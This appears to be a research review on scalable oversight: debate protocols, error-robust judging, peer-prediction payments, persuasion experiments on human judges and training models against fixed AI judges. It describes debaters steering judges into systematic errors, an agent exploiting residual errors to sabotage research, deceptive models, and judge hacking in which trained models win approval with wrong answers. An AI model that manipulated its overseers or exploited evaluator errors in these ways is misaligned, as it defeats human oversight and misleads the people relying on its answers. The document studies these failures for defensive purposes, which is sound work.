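Suppose one of nine judges knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and reports a 100% probability of yes. Seven other honest judges know nothing and report 50%. The ninth is an adversary who reports a 100% probability of no. If the correct answer were no, the informed judge would report no and the adversary could report yes, so the analyst would see the same set of numbers. The analyst can therefore do no better than answer 50%, while someone who saw only the honest reports could always be right by following the informed judge.

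Adding more uninformed judges doesn't change this. With *m* possible answers, *m* − 1 adversaries can make any panel of such judges useless, because each can support a different wrong answer with full confidence. For a four-option question, three adversaries are enough.

Guo and Kong show that the problem remains even when honest judges' signals are independent given the truth. One adversary is enough to raise the worst-case regret to 0.25 under a squared penalty, for a panel of any size, and always answering 50% gives the same worst-case regret. The adversary makes less difference in large panels. Their worst-case regret approaches 0.25 even without one, because the analyst does not know how informative each judge is.

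They also give a general measure of vulnerability for two-answer questions. Let S be the largest change that altering *k* reports could make to the forecast of an ideal analyst who sees only honest judges. Under the squared penalty, the worst-case regret is between S² and a fixed fraction of S² that depends on the situations considered. A panel that relies on a few unusually well-informed judges has a large S, since an adversary can imitate one of them and support the opposite answer. A panel with a few resistant judges is unequal in the same way, so a researcher would need a record of the judges' past accuracy to know whom to follow.

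### Bounding errors over questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests a way to handle corrupt columns directly. He limits the share of questions on which people are wrong, without limiting how many people are wrong on each. If every judge gives the same wrong answer to a question, it still counts as one bad question.

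The proposal builds on a theoretical model of debate in which a very long computation breaks a hard problem into many small questions, each answered by a person. Running the computation in full would give a safe answer but be impractical, so the debaters examine only part of it. Asking enough questions averages out random human errors, but systematic errors remain no matter how often the same question is asked.

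Irving therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a specified distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. In the modified debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions, which can make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever a person answers a marked question in the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

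Suppose Alice's statement is false and she can win only because people answer some questions wrongly. If those questions make up at most ε of the distribution, Bob can mark them all and substitute the correct answers. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice may lose when she is right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of questions.

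Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule the human answers to ten of them. If Alice's argument requires all of 20 human answers to support her, Bob can defeat it by overruling one. If it requires a majority of 99 answers and 66 support her, he would have to overrule 17, more than he is allowed.

Bob's rule must give a verdict on every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the model that plays Bob after the debaters have received the main question, and calls this copy Cliff. The protocol queries Cliff on whether to reject each smaller question and resets it to the saved state every time, so its answers cannot depend on what happened earlier in the debate. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many.

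This version may be difficult to use because Cliff has to plan his rejections before the debate begins. Irving considers building him up as the debate proceeds, but does not know how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. The exact guarantee also assumes unlimited debaters. Irving expects something meaningful to hold for limited debaters, but is not confident.

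### The questions people face and the questions debaters create

A fraction of questions is meaningful only relative to a distribution, and Irving describes two. The natural distribution might be the questions people normally receive, while the induced distribution is the questions trained debaters ask them at the end of a debate.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. If debaters learn to steer the debate toward those questions until they make up half of the questions people judge, people will be wrong half the time, even though their answer to each question has not changed. The 1% error rate on natural questions no longer describes how often they are wrong when judging debates.

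*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI systems do safety research. It argues that optimization will concentrate the systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, they still have to assume the limit on human error, because observing the questions does not show how often people answer them correctly. More training can also change the induced distribution after someone has checked it.

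The model also treats a person as a fixed process that takes a question and returns an answer, so a persuasive argument has to count as part of the question. Each new argument then creates a new question, and knowing how people usually answer the same question in plainer words may be little help in predicting how they will answer the new one.

### Can anyone measure the fraction?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many of the questions that matter, there are no true answers to compare human answers with.

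Dai also asked which questions have arguments that survive such errors, and gave an analogy suggesting that there may be few such questions. In the analogy, the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one. If Bob sees the main question first, he can mark every relevant program and stay within his limit. Alice then cannot win unless she can settle the question without the oracle. Dai was unsure whether Bob chooses after seeing the question, but in the version with Cliff, the question comes first.

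The earlier example has the same weakness. An argument that is robust when the distribution is narrow can fail when it is broad. If there were 100,000 possible questions instead of 1,000, Bob could mark 1,000 of them, including all 99 in Alice's majority argument.

Irving gave two replies about choosing ε. First, people sometimes answer more accurately with more resources, such as a team of experts with extra time. If researchers know the distribution, which Irving says is hard, they can use such answers to learn something about ε. For example, if experts overturn 8 of 400 ordinary judgments, the rate of errors that experts can detect is probably between about 1% and 4%. This estimate leaves out mistakes the experts share with the judges, and a persuasive argument may mislead the experts too.

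Irving's second suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. He concedes this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher. Neither reply addresses the halting analogy.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that manipulation may produce directed and predictable errors, whereas some other causes produce mostly random ones. Irving's protocol can handle directed errors as long as they stay within the fraction ε, but it does not stop a debater from creating more of them.

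A later theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), answers Dai's question about robust arguments more precisely. In its protocol, Alice divides a claim into smaller claims and loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities based on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

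Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random one of the papers she says support her, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false statement. If the same is true at three successive levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/64 per debate, and repeating the debate raises it. But if Alice's conclusion requires all of 99 smaller claims to be true, one hidden error is enough to make it false, and his chance can be as low as 1/99 at each level.

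Li and colleagues show that arguments with some redundancy are easier to check, but they treat the human's answer to the final question as correct by definition. Their guarantee therefore does not protect against a debater that has misled the human on that question.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also rely on redundancy. They prove that a verifier can check a single model's work with relatively few human answers if a small fraction of wrong answers would not change the result. They suggest making the result robust in this way by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing might help if an argument depends on particular wording. Asking more people helps only if the same argument does not mislead most of them.

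### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Irving is one of the paper's four authors. The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
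2. Playing well means giving correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting is safe enough to tolerate the remaining errors.

Irving's proposal concerns the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to cancel out over training, but systematic errors would train the agent to give wrong answers. They therefore need a limit on people's systematic errors. They also need a limit on how far an AI model that simulates human judges departs from them, since the model might deliberately misrepresent them.

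Trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, could provide some evidence about human error. But the results may not carry over to fields where researchers can't check the answers, and people may have biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how low the error rate must be. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Bob's right to overrule answers serves this purpose.

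The fourth claim also depends on the error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent will use every remaining error as harmfully as possible, and argue that sabotaging the research would still take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the next round of training and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. With a 1% error rate, the agent would take about 10 bad actions on average, too few to succeed. If persuasive arguments raised the true rate to 10%, it would take about 100, more than enough.

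Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgments will be among the hardest parts of the safety case. They also lack a reliable way to show that the agent isn't avoiding successful strategies during training. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

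## What paying labelers for honest reports can and cannot fix

The right payment can make honesty worthwhile for a strategic labeler, who reports whatever pays best, but not for an adversarial one, who lies regardless of payment. On any panel of paid judges, those who earn a flat fee per debate lose nothing by skipping the arguments and approving every answer. If judges instead earn a bonus for agreeing with one another, they may report what they expect the others to say.

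Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay each rater based on how their report relates to another rater's, so the researcher does not need an answer key.

### Paying for a good prediction

Suppose two judges check answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. Each judge identifies 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong answers accurately, and their errors are independent. When one judge thinks an answer is wrong, the other has only a 38% chance of agreeing, because most answers are correct. A bonus for agreement would therefore encourage the first judge to say "correct".

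Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced a solution in 2005, which Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) describe in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. It rewards reports that help predict what others will report:

1. The first judge reports "correct" or "wrong".
2. The researcher converts this report into a probability that the second judge will say "wrong". Here it is 38% if the first judge said "wrong" and 22% if the first judge said "correct".
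3. The second judge reports, and the researcher pays the first judge according to how accurate the prediction was.

The payment must follow a proper scoring rule, under which predicting the true probability earns the most on average. One such rule deducts the squared error of the prediction. Under this rule, a judge who thinks the answer is wrong loses 0.237 on average by saying so and 0.265 by saying "correct". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge can gain by lying if the other is honest.

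The researcher has to know the 38% and 22% in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this. The researcher can ask raters to predict one another's reports or give each rater many similar items.

It is also an equilibrium for both judges to always say "correct". Their average loss is then 0.047, compared with 0.187 when both are honest, and neither has to read anything. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the reports do not depend on the items. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls uninformative equilibria that pay better than honesty an "Achilles heel" of the method. It cites a proof that, with two raters, one item and two possible reports, such an equilibrium always exists if the rule uses only those reports and makes honesty an equilibrium.

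### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several items to separate informed agreement from blind agreement. In the simplest version of their rule, a judge earns 1 for agreeing with another judge on a shared item. The judge loses 1 if their report on a second item matches the other judge's report on a third. On average,

payment = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items.

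The table applies this rule to the two judges above.

| First judge | Second judge | Agreement, same item | Agreement, different items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always says "correct" | Honest | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Reports the opposite | Honest | 0.320 | 0.385 | −0.065 |
| Always says "correct" | Always says "correct" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. When judges are honest and their errors are independent, the average payment is 2θ(1 − θ) times the product of the two judges' J values, where θ is the share of correct answers. A judge who raises their J by reading more carefully therefore earns more. The payment is small here because 90% of the answers are correct, but the researcher can multiply all payments by a constant to make the effort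 worthwhile.

With more than two possible reports, rewarding only exact matches can discourage honesty. A student grader who thinks an essay deserves 4 out of 5 may reasonably expect another grader to give it a 5, and so have an incentive to report 5 too. Shnayder and colleagues therefore reward any pair of reports that occurs together more often than by chance. Under their rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and ignoring the items always pays less.

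These rules make uninformative equilibria less profitable but do not eliminate them. If everyone else always says "correct", an honest judge also earns 0.74 − 0.74 = 0, so careful reading brings no reward. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater. That rater must be honest and right more than half the time, but nobody needs to know who it is. It is unclear how often raters settle on uninformative reports in practice. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment in which this was a problem and another in which it was not.

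### Judges who sincerely report the wrong answer

Paying judges for honest reports can discourage them from skimming a debate or guessing what others will say. But it can't correct a judge whom a debater has persuaded of something false, because that judge is already reporting what they believe.

The next table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to the earlier example in which the debater steers three judges to the wrong answer on 20% of items. Agreement on different items is 50% in every row, because each answer is correct half the time.

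| Judge | Paired with | True accuracy | Agreement, same item | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 85% | 0.745 | 0.245 |
| Steered | Steered | 68% | 0.796 | 0.296 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 85% | 0.626 | 0.126 |

Steering lowers the judges' accuracy but raises their pay. The unsteered judge in the last row is the most accurate on the panel and earns the least. If that judge can tell which items the debater has steered, reporting the wrong answer on those items raises the payment from 0.126 to 0.296. The payment can therefore lead a judge who saw through the argument to hide having done so.

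Shnayder and colleagues mention a related objection from other researchers that raters may earn more by coordinating on a signal other than the one the researcher wants. A persuasive argument can act as such a signal, even if the judges never communicate. The critics propose checking a random sample of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider such checks too wasteful for motivating effort, but in debate the checks would also reveal errors that the judges share.

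### When some raters are adversaries

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies payments for crowds that contain both strategic and adversarial raters. The adversaries' reports change what the strategic raters earn.

Their simplest rule pairs each rater with a random other rater and pays according to how far the pair's joint reports differ from what independent reports would produce. The honest judges in the first example would again earn about 0.065. With many raters and items, an honest rater is guaranteed to earn within about 4α of what the best alternative strategy would earn, where α is now the share of adversaries. If adversaries make up more than about 1.6% of the crowd, 4α exceeds 0.065 and the guarantee is no longer useful.

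A second rule starts with an algorithm that limits the adversaries' influence on the estimated pattern of reports, so the gap shrinks toward zero as the numbers of raters and items grow. The theorem behind that algorithm allows at most one adversary per 900 raters, though Schoenebeck and colleagues note that a better algorithm would raise this limit. For items with a true answer, they also offer a rule that compares each rater's report with an estimate of that answer, but it assumes conditional independence, which steering violates.

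*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) models only self-interested raters, although Guo and Kong also cite it as a study of crowds with adversaries. The crowd is "hybrid" because some raters have detailed information, such as a probability of rain, while others know only whether rain is more likely than not. The payments encourage each rater to report honestly in the form that matches their information.

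Guo and Kong suggest that suitable payments could make the non-adversarial judges honest, as their theorem requires. Payments can therefore help a crowd meet the honesty requirement of such theorems, but they do not make honest judges accurate.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) addresses the different problem of finding the right answer when most people are honestly wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

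The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes when it is not. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, so each person predicts something between 65% and 95%. If both cases seem equally likely at first, those who answer yes predict 83% and those who answer no predict 69%. The average prediction is

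0.65 × 83% + 0.35 × 69% = 78%.

Only 65% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes, more than anyone predicted, and "yes" would win.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule selects the best answer under certain assumptions about voters, while choosing the most popular answer, or the one voters are most confident in, can fail under the same assumptions. The rule needs no record of past answers, so it works even for a single question. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests that included general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

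### What the rule would need from debate judges

The surprisingly popular rule can correct a persuaded majority only if some judges see through the argument and expect others not to. Suppose judges have learned from past debates that 90% of a panel accepts a right answer and 70% accepts a wrong one. The table shows what happens if they expect this pattern to continue and initially think an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

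| Answer under test | Debaters | Judges who accept | Average prediction | Majority verdict | Surprisingly popular verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | As persuasive as expected | 70% | 79% | Accept | Reject |
| Wrong | Its defender is more persuasive than expected | 95% | 81% | Accept | Accept |
| Right | Its opponent is more persuasive than expected | 75% | 80% | Accept | Reject |

In the first row, the rule corrects the majority. In the second, the debater has improved since the judges formed their expectations, and the wrong answer becomes surprisingly popular. In the third, the rule overturns a correct majority. The judges' expectations serve the same purpose as a calibration set, and further training of the debaters can make either outdated.

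A debater could also target the predictions directly, for example by telling judges that most people will miss the point of its argument. In the first row, the judges who accept the wrong answer predict that 81% will accept it. If the debater lowered that prediction to 65%, the average prediction across all judges would fall to 68%. The actual acceptance rate of 70% would then exceed the average prediction, and the rule would select the wrong answer. If judges correctly expect right and wrong answers to be equally convincing, their predictions match the vote, so the rule cannot tell which answer is right.

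The usual comparison of votes with predictions also assumes a large panel. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined marks from three AI models, so it used a variant based only on their predictions.

### Tests on language models

Peer prediction may be more useful for rewarding the models that give answers than for paying the judges who read them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another AI model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer:

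score = log(probability of the third model's answer after reading the first) − log(probability before reading it).

The idea is that a model that understands a problem can often help predict others' mistakes, while a less informed model cannot help predict a better answer. The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. Further training on these scores recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. In a separate evaluation, AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

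These results are encouraging because the reward acts on the model that might deceive. However, the training used a fixed set of 120,000 ranked pairs of answers, so the model could not keep trying new answers to exploit the expert. The theorems show that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models have the same beliefs about how their answers are related, or an approximate equilibrium if there are many varied models. In these theorems, an honest answer is the one the model privately holds, which can still be wrong.

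Another proposal, *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), uses peer-prediction rewards for AI judges. It assumes the judges' reports are conditionally independent because the models run separately. Separate runs prevent copying but not shared mistakes, as Kohli's nine AI judges showed.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open-weight models, sampling each 25 times per question. The rule did not consistently improve accuracy across four sets of yes-or-no questions. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. On questions about future events, the rule did no better than chance.

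The models predicted one another's votes much better than they identified the truth. The rule also works only if a minority knows the right answer and expects the majority to miss it, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely contain such a minority. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance even when they read a random string of characters and chose among four letters, none of which was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that need outside checking, rather than to choose the answer.

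## Experiments on how far arguments move human judges

Corrections, crowd methods and payments all work less well if a debater can change how often honest judges make mistakes. Several experiments measure how much people's error rates depend on how someone argues, who is arguing and what the judge already believes.

### The same evidence in a different style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence in a debate almost fixed and changed how one side presented it. They used four short detective stories with known solutions, such as one about a missing diamond necklace. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side described the events, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

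Liu and colleagues produced 68 debates, one plain and 16 altered for each story. In each altered debate, one side uses one of four styles that may exploit a weakness in human judgment. Each style appears in two versions on the true side and two on the false side.

After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. The table shows how far each style moved their verdicts toward the side that used it.

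| Style | What the debater does | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Reasons badly, for example by generalizing from one event | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal terms that add no information | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Uses more words and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
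| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

In the pooled results, the side with the altered style won 58.6% of the altered debates. Both sides used the styles about equally often, so that figure would have been about 50% if style made no difference.

Applying the styles to the true side in some debates and the false side in others helps show whether they attract judges or just make the debates harder to follow. If only the false side had used them, either effect could have explained a fall in accuracy. A style that attracts judges will also raise accuracy when the true side uses it, which confusion alone would not do. The reported figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used one of the styles and about 43% when the false side did. Accuracy was 51.5% across all the altered debates and 51.4% in the plain ones, so a researcher who looked only at overall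 accuracy would have concluded that style had no effect.

Even in the plain debates, the judges were barely better than guessing. Choosing the most suspicious innocent person probably contributed to this. Style may matter less when the evidence gives judges more help.

No single style had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each one, and there was no evidence that the four effects differed. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the styles as a group, but not about jargon or any other single style. The verbose version also contained an extra reason, so its effect may not come from style alone.

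Before the human study, six AI models judged every altered debate. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model switched toward the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from arguments that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and unscreened arguments might have a smaller effect. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, as a capable debater might.

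The interval accounts for chance differences between participants but not between stories. The experiment used only four stories, and others might give a different result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order never varied within a story, so the two stories in which the true side spoke second may instead have been harder. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two.

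Recognizing the style might offer some protection. About 30% of the people who judged altered debates could say which side had used the style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they answered after giving their verdict, so they may have been quicker to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who said they were familiar with a bias followed it as often as those who did not.

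### The same questions with a different advocate

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 700 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader had no opponent. Human persuaders were paid for succeeding, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

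| Persuader | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 85.1% | 35.4% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 0.43 |

Quiz takers were randomly assigned to persuaders, so the difference in error rates comes from the persuader and not from the questions or the people. If a researcher measured error rates with the human persuaders and then used those rates to score Claude, which was right about half the time, the bias formula would give a corrected score of about 64%.

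Michael and colleagues expected greater skill at arguing to make debate more accurate and consultancy, in which the consultant has no opponent, less accurate. They based this on the errors in their experiments with human-written arguments, where the debaters included 12 members of a university debate team. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant should be better at hiding it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters. Michael and colleagues noted that dishonest debaters would improve too.

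### When persuasive skill favors the truth

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI debaters on the same kind of science fiction questions. They made a debater more persuasive by having it write up to 32 versions of each argument and having another AI model pick the one it rated most convincing. This requires no answer key because the selection depends only on what is likely to win the judge's approval.

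More persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The main test used the best of 16 versions. The AI judge was right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy, while human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that the true side gains more from skill. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing wrong ones. If the true side's rating is higher by *d* points, then

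judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When the true side leads by 100 points, the judge's accuracy is 64%, and with a 200-point lead it is 76%. If both sides gain 100 points, the lead *d* and the judge's accuracy stay the same. Accuracy rises only if the true side gains more than the false side. Across 20 AI debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger lead when they argued for the truth.

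Consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter. The judge also had no opponent to supply what the consultant left out. In 74% of the consultancies that misled human judges, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant.

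Quotations from the hidden story, verified as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, probably explain much of the true side's advantage. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the AI judge became less accurate in both formats. With only the quotations, it was much more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. They also used only questions whose answers had seemed unambiguous to everyone who read the story without a time limit.

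This helps reconcile Liu and colleagues' results with those of the detective debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters could improve by finding better passages to quote, and the story usually contained more such passages for the true side. Liu and colleagues fixed most of the evidence in advance, so debaters could change little except the presentation, which either side could use equally well. Whether persuasive skill helps the judge may therefore depend on whether debaters use it to find evidence or to present it.

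The evidence that more persuasive debaters help judges is weaker for human judges than for AI judges. Khan and colleagues ran one further human experiment with two weaker debaters, and people were less accurate than with the stronger one, though the questions were different. People's results were very similar with both weaker debaters, even though AI judges had rated one far above the other. People and AI judges are apparently persuaded by different things, so a debater selected for persuading an AI judge may not be the one that persuades people most.

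The truth has less of an advantage when there is no text to quote and no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss physics, probability and logic puzzles with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. People in an earlier test had answered only 47% of these two-option questions correctly. Advisers arguing for the right answer were more persuasive than those arguing for the wrong one only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

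Judges' experience with an adviser also affected how often they followed it. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, an always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an always-right one. Judges of real debates would often lack this feedback.

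### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

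The consultancy average combines a rise in accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics with a fall from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views. The judge's first answer to each claim mattered even more, according to acceptance rates calculated from the reported results.

| Consultant's position | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 0.09 |
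| Opposite to the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% | 0.24 |

The false positive rate differed by 30 points between the two rows, although the model and its instructions were the same. A consultant that could choose its position might therefore get more wrong answers accepted by learning what its judges believe, without arguing any better.

Although a debate always contains a case against the judge's first answer, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate can also help people who start out mostly wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, single human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

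Judges can be biased without a prior opinion on a question if they know that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

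The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, and neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, although their confidence rose more when the answers were correct. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer.

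In a smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a short AI-written argument for each answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the AI and 75% for the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, which might have worked better.

Their main result matters for calibration as well as for judging. People who label items after seeing the model's answers may lean toward the model's mistakes, even if they then check other sources. An answer key made from those labels would share errors with the judges it is used to score.

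### Error rates without training

A single pair of error rates cannot describe the human judges in these experiments, because their false positive rate depended on the persuader in the quiz and on their own first answer in the COVID-19 study. Correction can also magnify a moderate change in these rates. If a debater used the detective debates' styles for right and wrong answers alike, and both acceptance rates rose by 8.6 points, the corrected score would rise by about 13 points for a judge with a J of 0.68, as in Michael and colleagues' debates.

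None of these experiments trained a debater on the verdicts of its human judges. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, and Khan and colleagues selected arguments that appealed to another AI model. The student debaters came closest to adapting to human judges, because they competed for a place on a leaderboard and learned the result of each debate. But they held only 154 debates, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a dishonest strategy their debaters never found.

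A debater trained on many thousands of human verdicts could discover such a strategy, and its effect might be much larger than 8.6 points. The debater might also learn to find better evidence, as Khan and colleagues' debaters seem to have done, and make its judges more accurate.

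## Experiments that train models to win over a fixed AI judge

Training a model on human verdicts takes many thousands of judgments, so researchers studying how optimization affects a judge usually train against an AI judge. They keep the judge fixed, so any change in its error rates must come from the answers and arguments it reads. If the questions have known answers that the researchers leave out of training, they can measure those error rates as training proceeds.

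These experiments often end in judge hacking, in which the trained model wins the judge's approval by exploiting its errors, without giving better answers.

### One model with no opponent

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on school math problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a judge that could not see the correct answer rated them. Training made the solutions with above-average ratings more likely. This is a form of consultancy in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

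Before training, Wang gave each judge a fixed cutoff at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which was right 33% of the time at the start. AUC is the chance that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | AUC before training | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Model's accuracy after |
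|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 9% |

Every judge came to accept far more wrong answers, while model accuracy stayed flat or fell. The larger model's accuracy started at 61% and ended between 43% and 61%, depending on the judge. Its judges' false positive rates rose to between 0.54 and 0.99.

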